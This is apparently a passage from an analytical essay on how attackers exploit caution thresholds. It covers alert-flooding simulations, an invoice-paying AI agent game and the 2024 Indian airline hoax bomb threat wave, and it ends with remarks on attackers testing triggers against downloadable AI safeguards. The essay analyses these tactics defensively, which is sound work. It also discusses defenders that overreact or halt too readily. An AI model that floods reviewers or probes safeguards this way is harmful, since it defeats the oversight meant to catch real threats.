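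A better response is to make sure that a flood of alarms never leads to payment without a check. If the agent sets doubtful invoices aside, a hundred fakes create a long queue for the reviewer, but the real fraud stays in the queue with them.

### Overloading the reviewer

When alerts go into a queue, the adversary can also attack the attention of the person working through it. In *RADAMS* (2021), Huang and Zhu model attackers who mix real attacks with "feints", harmless attacks meant only to raise alerts. For example, an attacker might keep trying wrong passwords on a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. Operators busy with the failed logins then miss the warnings from the temperature sensors.

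In the simulation, alerts arrive every 6 to 15 seconds on average. An alert that looks serious takes about 8 seconds to inspect if it is a feint and 20 if it is real. New alerts tempt the operator to abandon the current one, and too many make the operator less efficient. The proposed defence is software that de-emphasizes up to three of the following alerts, for instance by removing the sound, so the operator can finish an inspection. It learns from the operator's results how many to de-emphasize for each type of alert.

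This reduced the estimated loss by 16% to 20%, depending on the type of alert. For serious-looking alerts about physical equipment, the loss fell from $1,527 to $1,221. Muting resembles random halting in that the defender deliberately gives some alerts less attention. But the system queues unhandled alerts for later inspection, whereas the invoice agent in the game pays.

Huang and Zhu then gave the attacker a fixed budget of $270 a day, set the cost of a real attack at four cents, and varied the cost of a feint. When a feint cost a tenth as much as a real attack, the defender's loss rose steadily as the attacker used more feints. Once feints made up more than 80% of the attacks, muting no longer helped. When a feint cost half as much as a real attack, the most harmful mixture was about half feints and half real attacks.

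The difference comes from the attacker's budget, which buys 67,500 feints a day at the lower price but only 13,500 at the higher one, and 6,750 real attacks. Expensive feints add far less confusion and use up money that the attacker could have spent on real attacks. As in the invoice game, the defender gains a great deal when false alarms cost more to cause. Huang and Zhu also describe an "attacker's dilemma", in which attacking more often does more harm but may cost more than the attacker can afford.

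The operator in this study is a set of equations based on psychological research, and the dollar figures are assumptions informed by analysts' salaries and estimated losses. Like Turan's simulation, it doesn't measure how quickly real people stop paying attention, which a company would need to know to work out how many fakes its reviewer could withstand.

### The price of assuming the worst

A defender can respond to these possibilities by preparing for the most dangerous attacker imaginable. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) tested how this affects a defender that learns from experience. They simulated a network of 50 computers in which an attacker tries to spread ransomware, a program that locks files until the owner pays. The attacker wins by controlling more than 80% of the network, and the defender wins by removing the attacker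 or holding out until the game ends. False alerts also appear at random.

One defender trained against an attacker that could see everything the defender saw. The other trained against an attacker that could see only the computers it had taken over and their neighbours, a restriction the researchers consider more realistic. Each defender trained for 3,000 games and then played 500 evaluation games in each setting.

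| Action | Cost | Share of moves, trained against the all-seeing attacker | Share of moves, trained against the limited attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | 1.4% |
| Scan the network | 0.5 | 3.22% | 3.19% |
| Make a computer slightly less vulnerable | 1.5 | 16.1% | 20.68% |
| Make a computer very hard to attack | 4 | 38.83% | 41.33% |
| Restore a computer to its original state | 6 | 41.85% | 33.4% |

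The pessimistic defender restored computers more often than the other defender and never chose to do nothing. Its average move cost about 4.3 on the study's scale, against 4.0 for the other defender. It also did worse on average in the evaluations, although each defender did relatively better against the kind of attacker it had trained with. Galinkin and colleagues conclude that overestimating an attacker's knowledge makes a defender overreact to false alarms.

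The figures only partly support that conclusion. The pessimistic defender preferred drastic and expensive actions, but the figures don't separate its responses to false alerts from its responses to real ones, and restoring a computer that the attacker has taken over isn't an overreaction. The pessimistic defender also seems to have learned badly, since it settled on keeping its losses small instead of trying to win, and longer training made it worse. Some of the loss in performance may therefore come from the training method rather than from pessimism. Because the false alerts were random noise, the study also doesn't test whether an adversary could exploit such a defender by causing more of them.

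*Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (2022), by Galinkin, Pountourakis and colleagues, illustrates the danger more directly with a simpler model. The defender chooses in advance how many alerts to allow before shutting everything down. The attacker infects one more computer at each step and keeps them all if it leaves before the shutdown. The average score was 9.47 for an attacker who knew the threshold and could count the alerts, 3.82 for one who knew the settings but could not see the alerts, and 2.38 for one who knew neither.

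The threshold in that model is roughly the number of alerts expected by the time an attacker's own actions should have caused one. Suppose each action has a 10% chance of causing an alert, and background noise causes an alert in 30% of steps. The formula then sets the threshold at three alerts. Noise alone produces three alerts in ten steps on average, so a network with no attacker would soon shut itself down. The simulations always include an attacker, so the scores don't count the harm from these false shutdowns. According to the paper, a defender who assumes an all-knowing attacker will be very aggressive, and better assumptions may give users more working time.

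Preparing for the worst flood of fakes could also be expensive for the invoice company. If it commits to ignoring nine alarms in ten, it loses $9,100 instead of $1,000 in a month when nobody attacks.

Whether that is worth paying depends on how likely an attack is. If the agent halts at every alarm, an all-out attack costs the company $48,000 a month. Committing to the 10% rule is cheaper on average only if the chance of such an attack in a given month is above about 17%. With a $5 deposit, the company would not need to estimate that chance for an attacker who gains $5 per halt, because the attacker would lose money on the fakes even if the agent halted every time.

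## Hoax bomb threats to Indian airlines as a test of the account

The invoice company can only guess how an attacker would respond to a new threshold, but India's aviation security agencies changed theirs during an attack. From 14 October 2024, hundreds of messages, mostly from anonymous accounts, claimed there were bombs on Indian airliners. Every claim was false, but the existing rules required a full emergency response to many of them. The agencies rewrote those rules within the week.

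The case has nothing to do with AI, but both the costs and the change of threshold are on record. Airline staff estimated what a disruption cost, ministers told parliament how many people the police had arrested, and officials described the rule before and after it changed. Studies of attacks on language models usually count refusals without estimating their cost.

### A rule made for rare threats

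Under India's Bomb Threat Contingency Plan of 2014, every airport has a Bomb Threat Assessment Committee that decides whether a threat is "specific" or "non-specific". Kumar (2024), in *Bomb Threat Assessment Committee set up*, says the committee's members come from the aviation security regulator, the force that guards airports, the local police, the airport and the airline.

In The Week's *BTAC protocols tweaked in wake of hoax bomb flurry to airlines*, a security official explains that under the old test, a message counted as specific if it gave a flight number. The flight then had to divert or make an emergency landing and park in an isolated bay, and its passengers waited in the terminal while staff searched the aircraft and bags. Airlines publish their flight numbers, so anyone could meet the test at no cost.

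This mattered little while threats were rare.

| Year | Hoax bomb threats to airlines |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 |
| 2021 | 2 |
| 2022 | 13 |
| 2023 | 71 |
| 2024 | 728 |
| 2025, to 20 July | 69 |

The figures up to 2024 come from the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Threats to Airlines* (2025), a written answer to parliament, and the last figure comes from a later answer reported by NDTV (2025).

Other official totals for 2024 cover different dates or targets. The Week's *Airlines in India reported 809 hoax bomb threats in last five years* (2024) gives 719 up to 3 December. Ministers gave a total of 999 up to 14 November, which included threats to airports (Malay Mail, 2024). The Week's *2024 saw highest-ever hoax bomb threats against Indian aviation max through X* (2025) cites an official report's full-year total of 1,019 for airlines and airports.

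Indian airlines received 13 threats in 2022 and 728 in 2024, although the rule was just as easy to exploit in both years. Leverage was therefore a poor predictor of when an attack would come.

### The first week

On Monday 14 October, an account on X posted threats that diverted or delayed three international flights from Mumbai. Police detained a teenager, but at least ten flights had received threats within 48 hours, according to BBC News' *Hoax bomb threats spark panic for Indian airlines*.

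The next day, an Air India flight from Delhi to Chicago landed at Iqaluit, in far north-eastern Canada. The airport could not do the necessary checks for explosives, and the Canadian air force flew the 211 passengers on to Chicago 18 hours later. Michigan Public's *6 Indian airline flights declare emergencies amid spate of fake bomb threats* (2024) describes this diversion and several others, including that of a London-bound flight that British fighter jets intercepted.

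Dawn reported that Indian media had counted more than 90 threats by Sunday. The aviation minister said on Monday that eight flights had diverted in the past week, and that airlines and authorities had to follow a rigid protocol for every threat. Anyone who read the news now knew that a post on X could make an airliner divert, so imitators did not have to search for a trigger that worked.

### What a disruption cost

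No official total exists for the airlines' losses. When a member of parliament asked for one, the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Bomb Threat Calls to Various Airlines Across the Country* (2025) gave the number of threats and arrests but no sum of money.

Unofficial estimates come from Rediff's *80 more flights get bomb threats, Rs 600 crore lost* (2024), a financial analyst's article for The Secretariat, and *False Threats, Real Costs*, a column by Deshmukh, a retired naval aviation officer. Indian sources count money in lakh (100,000 rupees) and crore (10 million rupees). The conversions below use the exchange rate at the time, about 84 rupees to the dollar.

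| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Rupees | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former airline finance official | One domestic flight | 1.5 crore | $180,000 |
| The same official | One international flight | 5 to 5.5 crore | $600,000 to $650,000 |
| Unnamed airline executive | Any one incident | 25 lakh to 4 crore | $30,000 to $480,000 |
| Airlines, according to a senior officer | One hoax that led to the standard response | 3 crore | $360,000 |
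| Two former airline officials | About 170 flights threatened by 22 October | 600 crore | $71 million |
| Unattributed, cited by Deshmukh | The same wave | 80 to 100 crore | $10 million to $12 million |

The two totals differ by a factor of at least six. The larger one is a rough calculation, 170 flights multiplied by an average of Rs 3.5 crore. It assumes that every threatened flight was fully disrupted, and it weights domestic and international flights equally in the average. But 12 of the 13 threatened flights that the Indian airline IndiGo listed on 22 October were domestic. With that mix, the average would be about Rs 1.8 crore and the total about Rs 300 crore, or $36 million.

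The smaller total makes sense if most threats caused little disruption. At Rs 3 crore each, Rs 80 to 100 crore would cover 27 to 33 full responses, or one for every five or six threatened flights. The stopping cost would be about $360,000 per full response but would average only about $60,000 per threat.

Timing also affected the cost. Deshmukh notes that many threats arrived mid-flight, so the aircraft had to land at the nearest airport that would accept it. The airline might then need a fresh crew if the first had reached its legal limit on working hours.

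### What a threat cost its sender

Of the 1,019 threats in 2024, 611 came through X and 281 by email. Most of the X accounts were minutes old when they posted, and a single post often named several flights. The sender's effort was probably worth less than a dollar per flight, so $1 is a convenient upper figure.

The expected punishment is harder to estimate. Police arrested 13 people in 2024, or one for every 78 threats. If an arrest is as bad for the sender as losing $20,000, which is purely an assumption, the expected punishment averages about $260 per threat.

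That average combines senders who faced very different risks. Shukla's *Centre issues new guidelines to handle bomb threats on flights; details* reports the junior aviation minister's estimate that up to 80% of the threats came from abroad. If senders in India made the other 20% and accounted for all 13 arrests, their expected punishment would have been about $1,300 per threat, while senders abroad would have had almost nothing to fear. The risk varied even within India, since police in the state of Karnataka made no arrests over 94 hoax threats to airlines between 2021 and July 2025.

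The table gives leverage for each kind of sender at three estimates of the stopping cost.

| Sender | Trigger cost | Stop costs $30,000 | Stop costs $360,000 | Stop costs $650,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad, safe from arrest | $1 | 30,000 | 360,000 | 650,000 |
| Average risk of arrest | $260 | 115 | 1,400 | 2,500 |
| In India | $1,300 | 23 | 280 | 500 |

Leverage could be from 23 to 650,000. The stopping cost varies by a factor of about 22 and the trigger cost by a factor of 1,300, so most of the uncertainty is about the cost of punishment. These figures assume that every threat causes a stop. If only one in six does, they all fall by a factor of six, and the lowest becomes about 4, which means a hoaxer still does about $4 of damage for each dollar the hoax costs them.

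The government planned to raise the trigger cost by putting offenders on a no-fly list and allowing them to be arrested without a court order, according to ABC News' *India bringing in a new law*. Neither measure would do much to deter an anonymous sender in another country. Delhi police had asked X who was behind the accounts but could not get the details, and they suspected the senders had hidden their locations.

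### New questions for the committees

The regulator issued new guidelines on 19 October, five days after the wave began. The press first reported the change on 22 October and described the criteria more fully on 30 and 31 October.

The new approach was already in use on the night of Monday 21 October. Between 10:46 and 11:42 p.m., one X account claimed there were bombs on 30 flights, ten each from Air India, Vistara and IndiGo. Committees at seven airports classed all 30 threats as non-specific because a single account had posted them in under an hour. Under the old test, a flight number in each message would have been enough to make all 30 specific.

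Committees now had to ask who was making the threat, whether they had the means to carry it out, and what their motive might be. They also considered whether the sender had a verified account or links to a banned organisation, and whether political events made an attack more likely. They began by checking the passenger list for politicians, senior officials, celebrities and other prominent people who might be targets. If they confirmed that such a person was on the flight, they activated the full response at once.

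These questions raised the threshold and also gave the committees better evidence. A flight number is as easy to include in a hoax as in a real warning, so it is almost no help in telling them apart. A sender's history and resources are harder to fake. But some triggers were still easy to set off, since a hoaxer could claim to speak for a banned group or threaten a flight that a politician had announced taking.

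The government made other changes at the same time. According to the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Bomb Threats to Flights* (2024), committees began to meet by video link, which shortened their response time. The regulator also called for compulsory secondary checks at the aircraft steps on all flights, at a rate of 10%. Hoaxers cannot trigger these checks, which cost money every day.

### Whether disruption and threats fell

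Disruption per threat probably fell, though nobody published a count of diversions before and after the change. The clearest evidence is the night when none of 30 threats counted as specific. In 2024, the agencies classed 86% of threats as non-specific and 8%, or about 82, as specific, and no committee met for the remaining 6%. Even if all 82 specific threats came in October, they would be only 12% of that month's 687 threats.

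However, the figures do not fit the old rule neatly. Indian media counted more than 90 threats to flights in the first week. If most of them named a flight, committees applying the old test should have classed more threats as specific in that week than the agencies recorded as specific all year. Committees may have been departing from the test before the guidelines changed, or the agencies may have counted a post that named several flights as one threat.

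Reports from the days after the change also conflict. Scroll's *79 more flights get bomb threats in 24 hours* quotes an unnamed security official who said that threats to 23 IndiGo flights were all non-specific and that the flights continued to their destinations, but ABC News reported that IndiGo flights to Saudi Arabia and from Turkey diverted to the nearest airports for checks. Even non-specific threats took work to handle, as a senior officer said that every threat in 2024 led to at least limited searches.

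Threats rose at first. Airlines had received threats to about 170 flights in the nine days to 22 October, or 19 a day. By 30 October the total had passed 500, an average of about 41 a day since the change became public. Hoaxers threatened 95 flights on 24 October alone, as Kumar (2024) reported in *Government must diffuse bomb threat menace*.

The wave then ended quickly. Rediff's *Till Nov 14, airlines got 999 hoax bomb threats this year* (2024) gives official figures of 15 incidents in September, 666 in October and 52 in the first two weeks of November. About 20 more followed before the end of the year, judging by the rise in the total from 999 to 1,019.

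In the invoice game, an attacker who knows that the agent will ignore most fakes stops sending them. The fall in November fits that prediction, but the rise in late October does not, unless the hoaxers were slow to learn of the change or wanted publicity more than diversions. Other explanations for the fall are at least as plausible. Authorities had suspended or restricted 20 to 25 accounts by 22 October, the government had warned social media companies to remove hoaxes, and police had made arrests. An earlier wave also subsided while the old rule was still in force, from 116 hoax threats in June 2024 to ten in July.

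### Whether the higher threshold was wise

The agencies accepted a higher risk of giving a real bomb threat only a limited response. Deshmukh mentions the danger of another disaster like the 1985 bombing of Air India Flight 182, which killed 329 people. If the loss of an airliner and its passengers is valued at $1 billion, and a full response costs $360,000 and would prevent the whole loss, the caution threshold is 0.036%. This means a full response is worthwhile only if at least one threat in about 2,800 is real.

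The Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Establishment of New Protocols for Airline Security* (2024) says that the recent threats were all hoaxes, and the official report on 2024 says the same of all 1,019 threats that year. This is too small a sample to strongly support the new rule. By a standard statistical rule, an event that never occurs in n independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 1,019 threats, that upper limit is about one in 340, roughly eight times the threshold. The threats also weren't independent, since one account could send 30 in an evening, so the upper limit should be even higher.

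The break-even number of threats depends on how often a real bomber gives a warning. If that happened once every ten years, the old rule of responding fully to every threat would be worthwhile up to about 280 threats a year. It would have been right in 2023, when there were 71 threats, but wrong in 2024, when there were 728. If a real bomber gave a warning once a century, the limit would be 28 threats a year, and the old rule would already have been too cautious in 2023.

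The absence of a bombing since the change does not prove that the new rule is safe, because there would probably have been none under the old rule either. It also does not show what would happen if someone used hoaxes to prepare for a real attack. The main argument for the change is that the old test was poor. Thirty threats from one new account in an hour are much more likely to come from a hoaxer than from someone who has put bombs on 30 aircraft, and a committee can reasonably act on that without knowing the exact rate of real threats.

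### 2025 and 2026

Airlines received 69 hoax threats between January and 20 July 2025. At that pace the year's total would be about 125, a sixth of the 2024 figure but well above the 71 of 2023. The regulator kept training its staff, and 70 attended a course on assessing bomb threats that it ran with Britain's transport department (Ministry of Civil Aviation, 2026).

Threats could still stop a flight in 2026, particularly when somebody found a note on board. IBC World News' *Bomb threat diverts Air India flight* (2026) reported that in August, an Air India flight from Saudi Arabia to Delhi landed at Ahmedabad after a crew member found a threat written on tissue paper. In November, a crew member on a flight from Kolkata to Mumbai found a handwritten note in the lavatory that warned of a hijack at 11:10 a.m. All 105 passengers had to get off, and the aircraft left seven hours late. Prokerala's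 *Air India passenger held over hoax hijack threat on Kolkata-Mumbai flight* (2026) adds that the authorities handed a passenger over to the police.

A note on board is better evidence than a post on X, because it shows that someone with a threat to make has been inside the aircraft. It is also much harder and riskier to send, because the sender needs a ticket or a job that gives access to the aircraft, and the police have a short list of suspects. At the Rs 13 to 17 lakh an hour given in Kumar's article, a seven-hour delay would cost about $110,000 to $140,000. If the chance of arrest is one in two, and an arrest is again as bad as losing $20,000, the trigger cost is at least $10,000 and leverage is no more than 14. A full response to such notes is therefore much harder to exploit than the old response to posts.

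Airlines elsewhere remained exposed to bomb threats. In early November 2026, European flights received more than 20 bomb alerts in three days, according to Hindustan Times' *20+ alerts in 3 days, from Dublin to Milan* (2026). CNA's *Fighter jet escorts, flight diversions* (2026) describes them as a wave of hoaxes and found no clear pattern in the choice of airlines and airports.

### Differences from an AI system

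The people who judged each threat to the Indian airlines could use information that was not in the message. They noticed that one account had threatened 30 flights and concluded that all 30 threats were hoaxes. An AI agent that assesses each input separately would treat them as 30 unrelated alarms unless its designers let it compare them.

The agencies could also change the rule in five days by issuing new guidelines. A company can adjust the threshold of a separate classifier just as fast, but if the caution comes from a language model's own training, the company may have to retrain and retest the model.

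The committees were at a disadvantage in speed, because officials from several agencies had to meet, sometimes for dozens of threats in a day, whereas software could sort thousands of messages in that time. But hoaxers could not practise on a committee in private. Each attempt was public and carried some risk of arrest, while an attacker who can download an AI safeguard can test as many triggers as they like before using one.
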